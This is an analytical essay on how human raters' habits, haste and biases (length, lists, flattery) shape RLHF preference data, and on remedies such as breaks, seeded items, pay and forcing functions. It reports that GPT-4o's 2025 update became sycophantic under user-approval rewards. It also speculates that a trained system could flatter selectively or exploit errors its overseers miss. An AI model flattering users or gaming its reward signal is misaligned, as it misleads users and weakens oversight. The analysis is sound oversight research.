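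The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model, because real oversight does involve hurried raters. It is much less convincing about the language model, because developers who noticed that their model couldn't see most of the text it was asked about would normally fix that. The reading result is therefore better evidence about what training does when a model can't find the right answer than about ordinary RLHF. Both teams also used models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are tiny and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of either result may not carry over to current systems.

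### Length and style

If raters habitually picked longer answers, the answers they chose should be noticeably longer on average than the ones they rejected. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined, the chosen answers averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. Some raters could still have had a strong habit of picking longer answers, but most of them can't have.

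In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer of two outputs was also the better one 99.3% of the time. People picked the better output in only 66.9% of comparisons, so they weren't simply choosing the longer one, which would have made them right almost every time. A follow-up with 12 people and 300 judgements reversed which output was longer. However, *JudgmentBench* warns that the follow-up doesn't separate a bias towards length from a response to quality, since the extra text may have been useful and the rewriting may have changed more than the length.

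The same difficulty affects research on experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the judgements of more than 700 clinicians from at least 28 countries, who compared answers to medical questions and scored them on several criteria. The preferred answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model fits the choices) of 0.588 against 0.551.

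Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but only length clearly is one, because a clinician has to read an answer to judge whether it is complete. The two groups of features also seem to overlap a good deal, since a model that included both reached only 0.731.

Clinicians rarely chose against their own judgement. In 2.1% of comparisons they picked the answer they had scored as less accurate, and in 4.0% the one they had scored as more harmful. They scored both answers as equally accurate in about 37% of comparisons and as equally harmless in 42%. Choosing the clearer of two equally safe answers is reasonable, so a real liking for clear answers could explain most of the pattern. However, the same clinician gave both the preference and the scores, so the two would agree just as well if she chose by routine and then filled in scores to match.

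Reward models seem to rely on surface cues more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had an AI model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority view with the choices of four reward models. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

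The reward models probably exaggerated weaker patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. But people in the experiment also preferred lists, as the reward models did, and habit is an unlikely reason. For four of the five features, including lists, each person judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in writing. They seem to have preferred lists because they found them easier to read.

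These raters show how people judge when they are fresh and have to explain their choices. Nobody appears to have given the same pairs to people who have rated answers every day for months. If experienced raters favoured padded or vague answers more than newcomers did, habit would be a much better explanation for the patterns in the training data.

A developer who replaces people with an AI judge may also make the problem worse. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) examined 419 cases in which GPT-4o and people disagreed about which of two long answers was better. In 248 of them (59%), GPT-4o preferred the longer answer and people the shorter one. Llama 4 was nearly balanced between longer and shorter answers, so not every AI judge has this bias.

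Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have corrected for it. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), several newer reward models penalise long answers because their makers trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length. In some cases the correction went too far, and the models scored short wrong answers above correct ones. If a language model were trained with a reward model that penalises length, padding its answers would not raise their scores, even if raters still habitually chose longer ones. Length is probably the cue least likely to cause trouble today because it is so easy to measure, and a habit based on a cue no one has thought to measure would be harder to correct for.

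### Flattery

Models trained on human approval often agree with users who are wrong. Sharma and colleagues analyzed human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's beliefs, even after accounting for how truthful the replies were. In later work on reward models, Shapira and colleagues cite this analysis and show how training can amplify the tendency to agree with mistaken users.

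Raters' habits are not an obvious explanation for sycophancy, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe is a relation between the prompt and the reply. A rater can see at a glance that one answer is longer, but to see that it agrees with the user she has to know what the user believes. She could learn to respond to a warm opening sentence without reading further, since praise is quick to recognise, but a reply that accepts a false premise without comment has no such signal.

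Some raters favor agreement because they share the user's mistake, while others prefer it because they find it kinder. A reference answer would help raters who don't know the facts, but those who think kindness matters more would need a different remedy.

People don't seem to enjoy all flattery, though. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the more flattering reply only about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75–85% of the time. The replies praised whoever wrote the question, not the people judging them, and flattery aimed at someone else may just look excessive.

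### Approval from users

In the clearest public case of approval making a deployed system behave badly, the approval came from users rather than paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

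OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The later account is the company's own early assessment and doesn't say how much each change contributed, so the thumbs data may have been only a small part of the cause.

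The model did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both measured whether people liked the replies. If users liked flattery, flattery would look like an improvement in the trial.

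The most natural explanation for the users' ratings is that they really liked the replies they gave a thumbs-up. Users rate their own conversations when they feel like it, with no quota or timer, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they clicked automatically. They may also have lacked the information to judge some replies well. Someone who asks whether to quit her job and gets an enthusiastic yes knows immediately how the reply makes her feel, but she may not learn for months whether the advice was good.

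Chandna and colleagues use this distinction in their case against the reading experiment. They accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems. But they attribute those cases to feedback from users, which they consider importantly different from the judgements of paid raters.

Paid raters and users differ in ways that affect which weaknesses a system could exploit. A paid rater usually judges replies to someone else, follows written guidelines and repeats the task hundreds of times, so she is less susceptible to flattery and has more opportunity to form habits. A user judges replies to herself, has no guidelines, and may give feedback only occasionally. Chatbot Arena falls in between, because its visitors compare two answers side by side, as raters do, but write the questions themselves.

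A chatbot may also have more information about its users than a standard reward model has about individual raters. ChatGPT's memory feature keeps details about a person from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. A system with such records, trained on users' approval, could in principle learn to flatter only the people who respond to flattery and be blunt with everyone else, and an average over all users might not reveal the problem.

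After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking users about the same reply again some weeks later could also help separate the possible causes. A user who approved of advice but regrets it after seeing the results was missing information. If she still prefers the flattering reply after learning how things turned out, she probably likes it. If she can't give any reason for her original click, and clicks the same way on replies she hasn't read, habit becomes a serious possibility.

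## Changing the pace and mix of rating work

Employers can change how long raters get for each item, when they rest, what they judge next and what they are paid for. Any of these changes could make habitual answers less likely, though employers can't do much about what raters find kind or persuasive. Researchers have rarely tested such changes on people who rate AI outputs, so much of the evidence comes from studies of people who search images for tumours, weapons or letters.

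### More time for each item

In Hardwick's experiment, people gave the habitual response when it was ready before the right one, so giving raters more time should help. But raters who take longer produce less training data, and UK AISI lists as an open question whether extra time to reflect would help or hurt overall. It also asks whether raters can learn to divide their time well, since the best policy is to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard.

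Whether many quick ratings work better than a few slow ones depends on what kind of errors raters make. Suppose a developer has 30 minutes of rating time for each pair of answers and follows the majority. That allows 15 two-minute ratings, each right 70% of the time, or five six-minute ratings, each right 75% of the time. If the errors are random and independent, the majority is right more often with the quick ratings.

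Now suppose that hurried raters share a habit of picking the longer answer, and that the shorter answer is better in a fifth of pairs. Hurried raters are right 40% of the time on those pairs and 77.5% of the time on the others, so their overall accuracy is still 70%. Slow raters override the habit and are right 75% of the time on both kinds of pair.

| Ratings per pair | Majority is right, random errors | Majority is right, shared habit |
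|---|---|---|
| 15 quick | 95% | 84% |
| 5 slow | 90% | 90% |
| 45 quick | over 99% | 82% |
| 15 slow | 98% | 98% |

If the raters share a habit, tripling the budget makes the quick ratings slightly worse, because a larger group is more reliably wrong about the pairs in which the shorter answer is better. These numbers are invented, and few developers buy 15 ratings of one pair. But a reward model fitted to single ratings of many similar pairs averages over those ratings in much the same way.

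The example also assumes that extra time removes the habit. That is doubtful if the habit determines what a rater looks for, because she could spend all six minutes on her usual checks.

The direct evidence on AI-related work mostly compares people who chose to work at different speeds. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Time spent on the task barely correlated with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower people missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Because participants set their own pace, the study doesn't show what a longer time limit would do.

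Speed isn't a reliable sign of carelessness either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each compared 60 pairs of stories, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. One of the faster raters was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. Excluding this person's ratings changed the overall result about as much as excluding those of much slower raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends reviewing unusually fast ratings, which seems sensible as long as the employer doesn't reject them automatically.

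An enforced wait is a cheaper remedy than a longer time limit. Srinivasan and Thomason tested one in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) with people answering science questions. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's answer and decided whether to switch. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. In one group, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before deciding whenever their trust rose above 8. This group accepted fewer wrong answers from the AI and made more correct decisions than a group without the wait.

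Whenever people in another group had low trust in the AI, a message saying it was thinking appeared for ten seconds before its answer. This didn't improve their decisions. A wait may help only when people already have something to consider, but the comparison can't show this because the two waits targeted opposite mistakes (trusting the AI too much and trusting it too little).

No group in the study had to wait on every question, and a constant wait might lose its effect. Explanations of why the AI might be wrong generally helped less when people saw them every time. But to use waits selectively, an employer would have to know when a rater's trust was high, and the researchers' best estimate of trust from behaviour had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

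A ten-second wait adds about 3% to a five-minute rating but makes a one-second approval take eleven times as long. Users who already switch off approval prompts to save effort would have the wait as another reason to do so.

Whether a delay helps also depends on why people miss things. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, describe earlier experiments in which an enforced delay eliminated misses caused by pressing "absent" too soon in easy searches. Longer search times didn't reduce misses in difficult searches. So a short delay should help an approver who notices a dangerous command just as she clicks, but probably not one who doesn't recognise the danger.

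Longer time limits have had mixed results when people work with AI advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes one study in which extra time made people less likely to stay close to an AI's recommendation. In another, time pressure could increase or decrease reliance on the AI, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

### Breaks and shift length

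Radar operators in the Second World War detected fewer aircraft and submarines after the first 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. Laboratory studies found similar declines, and regulators responded with rules such as a break every 20 to 30 minutes for baggage screeners.

A much larger study of real work found no clear decline. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 specialists read mammograms from more than a million women in England. The specialists set their own pace and chose when to rest. Their rate of detecting cancer didn't reliably change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% at the start to 3.2% by the 200th case, mostly because there were fewer false alarms.

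The order of cases doesn't explain this, because in half the sample two specialists read the same batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on. But the study can't rule out a moderate decline in detection. Its estimate, compounded over 200 cases, is a fall of about 8% in the odds of detecting a cancer, with a margin of error from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the specialists' threshold for reporting cancer rose while they worked, as thresholds do when targets are rare. Breaks partly reset it. The specialists called back about 5% of women when they started a session after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes. If approvers are similar, a break would make them more likely to refuse both dangerous and harmless commands.

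Taylor-Phillips and colleagues summarise a study of baggage screeners that also gives little support to fixed breaks. Screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time found about as many simulated threats as those who could work for up to an hour and rest when they wanted. For other jobs, the review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* finds that studies of how long people should work without a break often seem to contradict one another, possibly because the jobs differ.

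Raters with a timer and a quota don't have the freedom these specialists had, so they may tire more. Letting them choose when to rest looks like a better first step than imposing a schedule. This costs raters little if their breaks are paid, but those paid per task lose money whenever they stop. A break may also relieve tiredness, but it is unlikely to undo a habit that took months to form.

### Varying the work

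If a familiar situation triggers a habit, changing the situation might prevent the habitual response. The best evidence is the phone experiment by Vance's team, in which students' refusals of risky apps fell much less when the warnings kept changing in appearance. Changing the look of an approval prompt takes very little work, so it is worth trying. It may do less for a rater who favours long answers, because she is responding to the length of the answers, which a new layout doesn't change.

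Mixing question types could help more. In Held's spaceship game, frequent switching seemed to make people rely somewhat more on working out consequences. An employer could mix medical and travel questions, or avoid long runs in which the longer answer is always better. But raters would then have to keep several sets of guidelines in mind, which could make them rely more on habit.

Variety may also lose some of the benefits of specialisation. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes an experiment in which people who each searched for a different type of target missed fewer rare targets than people who searched for every type, even though specialising makes each person's work more repetitive. The best compromise might be to give raters one kind of fault to look for and change it every few days, but this is a guess.

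Employers can also vary the order of items between raters, so that any lapses late in a shift affect different items. The English mammogram data came from a trial that tested this by having the second specialist read cases in the reverse order. Reversing the order made no difference, perhaps because detection hardly declined during a session. Randomising the order for each rater is nearly free, but it can't help with a habit that raters have all day.

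### Seeded items

Adding known flaws to the work raters review tests them and may also improve their attention. When flaws are rare, people want more evidence before reporting one, so making flaws more common should lead raters to report them on less evidence.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. Only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. It added short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. Chen and Howe describe ten blocks of 40 searches, half of them with a target, among 1,000 searches in which only 2% had one. People found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

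Becker and colleagues instead spread the seeded items through the work. In one of their experiments, 81 students searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Adding 50 seeded searches to 150 ordinary ones increased the work by a third and modestly raised detection in the ordinary searches, from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms.

Detection improved mainly for targets that resembled the seeded ones. When 80% of the seeded searches contained one letter, detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. In another experiment, detection didn't improve for a letter that never appeared in the seeded searches. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen most often in the seeded searches.

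Planting errors in rating work has a serious limitation. If an employer plants wrong doses in medical answers, raters may get better at noticing wrong doses but no better at noticing invented references. An AI system could still benefit from kinds of errors that nobody thought to plant.

Telling raters their results on seeded items seems useful, but doing so for every item could backfire, because constant feedback makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. According to Caruso and colleagues, feedback during bursts when targets are common makes people more willing to report them, because people use the bursts to judge how common targets are. In Becker's experiment, seeding helped even without feedback, though people who received feedback were more accurate overall.

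Seeding also takes up labour that could be used in other ways. Chen and Howe compared it with double reading, in which two people check every image and a third settles disagreements. With seeding, only one person checked each image at first, and the time saved was used to check added images with known targets. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets and raised more false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with targets from those without. They also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Only 14 people did the initial searches, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

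The participants knew that images had been added and why, and their threshold still fell, so an employer probably doesn't have to keep the seeding secret. But the seeded targets looked exactly like the real ones. If seeded items are easy to recognise, a rater can check those carefully, judge everything else by habit, and still score well on the seeded items.

Airports face the same problem. Many countries require them to use software that adds a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells screeners it was fake once they spot it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports that adopted the system detected more threats than airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. Because the performance data are secret, outsiders can't tell how large the benefit is or which kinds of inserted image work best.

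Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, conclude that test items for AI preference ratings should look like ordinary items and have a nearly certain answer. In their experiments, such items revealed more about raters' behaviour than standard attention checks, which tell raters which response to choose. However, a pair with a nearly certain answer is usually easy to judge, and habit should matter most when the two responses are close in quality. These test items could therefore detect a strong habit but miss a weak one that still affects the data.

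*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves rather than whether they agree with experts, because people can have different preferences without being careless. This doesn't require a known correct answer, but a rater who always picks the longer response would pass.

The amount of seeding also matters for approvers. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, making one in ten look dangerous takes about 110 harmless imitations for every 1,000 real commands. Approvers would then see 11% more prompts, and they may also refuse more safe commands because they expect danger more often. The imitations would have to keep changing, or approvers would learn to recognize them.

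### Pay

Paying a fixed fee per task rewards speed. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) suggests that hourly pay could discourage rushing because it covers all the time raters spend working. But it warns that vendors may still set productivity quotas, as call centres do. A rater whose hourly wage depends on meeting an average of five minutes per task still has a reason to hurry.

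Higher pay sometimes improves work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) randomly assigned 800 crowdworkers to four pay schemes for a spot-the-difference task, and simply paying more produced better work. Other studies found no effect. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* suggests this may be because money helps when extra effort can improve the result, and because it may help moderately engaged workers more than those who are already very engaged or not engaged at all.

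Accuracy bonuses have a mixed record in work closer to rating. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra 75 pence, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%, but the offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The task may also have been too hard for extra motivation to help, since people caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules.

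*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) found that, among 307 people labelling images, a £3 accuracy bonus on top of £4.50 raised accuracy by only 3%, while clear rules raised it by 14% compared with vague standards. The group given both the rules and the bonus was the most accurate but also the slowest, at 3.4 seconds per image, 32% longer than the fastest group. If the guidelines are at fault, rewriting them is a much better use of money than paying a bonus.

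Trust in the employer also matters. Crowdworkers surveyed for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) said that bonuses make them try harder, but worried that the bonuses might never arrive. One warned that very high rates make people rush to finish as many tasks as they can before other workers take them. Limiting the number of tasks per person would remove the incentive to rush.

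A bonus also needs a good measure of accuracy. If an employer measures accuracy by agreement with other raters, and the raters share a habit, the bonus rewards the habit. Seeded items, whose correct answers are already known, are a better measure, provided they include pairs in which the habitual choice is wrong.

Most of these experiments test effort, so they are better evidence about satisficing than about habit. Ceceli, Myers and Tricomi (2020), in *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits*, tested whether money could also disrupt a response that people had practised all their lives. Students had to press a key for a green light and do nothing for a red one, or the reverse. Each light appeared for 0.4 seconds. They made more mistakes when green meant stop, but swapping blue and purple lights made no such difference. Across the groups that received no feedback in two later experiments,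 people correctly held back 64% of the time when green meant stop and 74% of the time when purple did.

In the second experiment, half of the students saw their score before the colours swapped meaning. Their ability to hold back fell as much as the other students'. In the third, the experimenter also gave students who saw their score a surprise $5 and said they had earned it through their performance. Their accuracy fell significantly less than that of students who received neither the score nor the money, and their fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

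This evidence is encouraging but preliminary. Each group had only 25 people, and no group received the money without the score, so the money might not have worked alone. The test also began immediately afterwards and took about five minutes, so the effect might not last a whole shift. Paying $5 for every five minutes of better attention would add $60 an hour to the wage.

The result also complicates the distinction between habit and satisficing. If a pay rise improves a rater's judgements, she may have been saving effort because the pay didn't justify careful work, or she may have had a habit that the extra money gave her a reason to override. To tell these apart, an employer could try to find out whether she knew, before the pay rise, that she wasn't checking the answers fully.

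## Changing what raters must do and how their answers count

A rater with better pay and more time can still judge each item out of habit. Employers can also redesign the task so that it requires some thought, or give her help from another AI. Developers can decide how much each of her answers counts in training.

### Committing to an answer first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can continue. Medicine and aviation have long used such steps, such as checklists and a pause before a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions using photographs of meals. Participants had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals.

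Some people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. With the forcing functions, people had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The three versions gave similar results, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
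| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, people with a forcing function did much better than people who saw the suggestion immediately, but much worse than people without any AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, which implies that forcing also led people to reject some of the AI's correct suggestions.

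Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they weren't significantly less willing to use them. People who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so an employer who chose a design by asking raters which they preferred could pick the wrong one.

Later results are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) concludes that forcing and deliberation help people rely on AI appropriately. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of diabetes prediction in which guided reflection combined with explanations made people less reliant on the AI and more accurate. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful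 thinking.

A recent experiment comes closer to an approver's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered how the result would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

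The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, significantly fewer than the group that considered changes. However, neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, although it did not improve accuracy over looking for assumptions alone.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups' accuracy in exactly the opposite order. It also shows people as more accurate on the flawed tasks, whereas the raw figures show them as less accurate. The simplest explanation is that the analysis coded correct answers as errors. If so, the results would favour asking questions about assumptions over asking none, but the analysis as published can't establish which is better.

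The people in these experiments all received an AI's advice or plan. There is no advice to withhold from a rater comparing two answers, but she could write down what a correct answer must contain before opening either one. An approver could state what she expects the next command to change. Either step might interrupt a habit because it requires a response specific to the item, not just a practised click.

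The forcing step could also become routine. These experiments were too short to show whether it does, because participants saw only 12 scored meals with each design or reviewed only five writing tasks. The phone experiment by Vance's team suggests that changing the questions would slow the decline, but a rater who answers hundreds of them could still learn one phrase that satisfies every version.

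### Written reasons, checklists and accountability

There is less direct evidence on asking raters to write reasons. Some people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily justified answers they had rejected, so a fluent reason doesn't prove that someone deliberated. A rater who always picks the longer answer can write "more detailed" every time, and that reason will often be true.

Asking raters for a reason before they choose should help more, and so should asking for something they can't supply out of habit, such as the sentence that decided their choice. Employers could then check whether a rater's reasons would fit other items equally well. They could ask for reasons on only a random fifth of items, which would add 8% to the working time if a reason takes two minutes and an ordinary rating takes five.

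Morris and colleagues found that people mostly think of options that have been valuable in the past, so a checklist could remind raters to look for faults that wouldn't otherwise occur to them. But a fixed list can become a new routine, and training could favour answers that satisfy the list but have other faults. Rotating a few unusual checks would make the list harder to exploit, though raters would need to learn each new check.

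Many raters are already accountable for their accuracy through weekly grades or the threat of suspension. What they are accountable for probably matters more than how strict the employer is. Measuring raters' agreement with their colleagues won't expose a habit they all share, but raters have a reason to check each item if a supervisor will pick a few at random and ask how they checked them. No one appears to have tested this with people who rate AI outputs for months, and the questioning would take supervisors' time as well as raters'.

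### Help from another AI

An AI assistant can point out flaws that a rater would miss, but the rater may get into the habit of agreeing with it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

The most useful evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. The team also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

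Across 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict was right 87.7% of the time and the raters' majority verdict 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Dividing the work this way may also help against habit, since it spares raters many easy items on which the same response is nearly always right. But nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. Going by the published percentages, there were about 125 of these, more than half of all its errors. A system trained against this arrangement could benefit from errors the fact-checker reliably misses, even if every rater thought carefully.

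Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help with the sentences the AI was unsure about, giving each kind to a different group of raters. Only showing raters the search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did no worse than raters without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

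Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

Showing raters a debate, with one AI argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate, neither helped nor misled them. The researchers suspect that people ignored the debate. They note that in earlier studies debate helped only when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. These raters could search the web themselves, so they may not have needed the debate.

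Critiques have also had limited success. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in another model's output, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Explanations in general may help only when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task themselves. This would also explain why quotations worked well for fact-checking, since comparing a sentence with a quotation is quicker than finding the quotation.

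Jain and colleagues later repeated the tests when the pool of raters had more practice. Unassisted raters were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% (counting individual answers, not majorities). Evidence no longer helped them, and they were significantly less accurate when shown the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, than when working alone.

This improvement is evidence against the idea that practice quickly makes raters careless. But some weaker raters may have left the pool, and even the practised ones had far less experience than someone who rates full time. The verdicts may have done harm because people had begun to defer to them out of habit. Or people may have deferred no more than before, but lost more by deferring because their own judgement had improved.

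An employer could separate these explanations by planting wrong verdicts and checking whether raters accept more of them as they gain experience. Asking raters for their own verdict before showing them the AI's would also give the developer an independent judgement to combine with the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that combining independent judgements this way increases accuracy.

### Confidence, repeated items and "can't tell"

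Raters can report how sure they are, which lets developers give less weight to near-ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers and could call one "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same. Ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

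If a rater picks her usual side of a pair with probability *p* each time, and ties are ignored, the chance that two separate choices agree is:

P(same choice twice) = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to a *p* of 80%. This rate is an average. People repeated their strong preferences more reliably than their slight ones, so the researchers tested their models only on the strong preferences.

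Dropping slight preferences should also remove many habitual choices, which are most likely in near-ties. It wouldn't remove habitual choices that feel certain to the rater. The strength of preference that raters report hasn't proved very informative elsewhere either. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used it to train a reward model, and the model's score on an independent benchmark rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance.

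A "can't tell" option goes further by letting raters decline to choose. In the earlier example, a rater with a strong habit but no preference picked the longer answer 88% of the time. Over 100 such pairs, the longer answers get 76 more votes than the shorter ones. If she says "can't tell" for three quarters of the pairs, the gap falls to 19 votes, and pairs with a clear difference make up more of the data. The remaining votes are just as biased, so the option helps only if she notices that she has no preference.

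Instructions can discourage raters from using a "can't tell" option. Jain and colleagues offered "Can't confidently assess" but asked people to avoid it, and counted it as incorrect. That makes sense when measuring how many sentences people judge correctly, but a company that did the same would encourage its raters to guess. Raters paid per item could also choose "can't tell" just to finish sooner. Mixing in items with a clear answer would show whether they did.

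### What a fast answer means

Response time is appealing because companies can record it without asking raters to do anything extra. The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers evidence for each option until the balance reaches a threshold. Evidence builds up quickly when one option is much better, so a fast choice suggests a strong preference. If *r* is the difference in value between options A and B, and *a* is the threshold, then:

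P(chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ar))

Average decision time = a × tanh(ar) / r

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When *a* = 1, the two formulas give a simple way to estimate the preference, as Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, explain:

r = average choice / average decision time

Each choice of A counts as +1 and each choice of B as −1. If someone always picks A, her choices alone can't show whether she prefers it moderately or overwhelmingly, but her response times can. In simulations by Kaufmann and colleagues, a model that also used response times matched the usual method with 61% to 83% of the data.

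But habitual choices are fast too. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that people also decide faster, and less consistently, when their threshold is low. Habit could also give the usual response a head start towards the threshold. The table applies the formula for *r* to four invented raters, with A as the longer answer and time in arbitrary units. The habitual rater starts 80% of the way from the midpoint to the threshold for "longer".

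| Rater | True preference for the longer answer | Picks it | Average time | Estimated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, strong preference | 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Careful, weak preference | 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| Hasty (threshold 0.5), weak preference | 0.5 | 62% | 0.24 | 1 |
| Habitual, no preference | 0 | 90% | 0.36 | 2.2 |

The formula assigns the habitual rater the strongest preference of the four, though she has none. Her choices alone would have given an estimate of 1.1, so using her response times doubles the error. A developer who treats fast answers as a sign of conviction could therefore strengthen the habit instead of correcting it.

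In principle, an analyst could tell the two kinds of fast choice apart by sorting a rater's choices by speed. A head start mainly affects the quickest choices, because a slower decision gives the evidence time to outweigh it. In this model, a real preference affects quick and slow choices equally. If the rater's liking for length fades in her slower choices, as the old responses did in Hardwick's experiment, a head start is the likelier explanation.

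But habit might also change how a person weighs the evidence throughout the decision. *Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* examined people's tendency to repeat or avoid their previous choice in six sets of perceptual judgements. Differences between people came mainly from a bias in how they accumulated evidence, not from starting out closer to one answer. *Catecholamines reduce choice history biases in perceptual decision making* replicated this result. Repeating the last choice isn't the same as a habit formed over months, but if the two work alike, habit would look like a real preference in slow choices as well.

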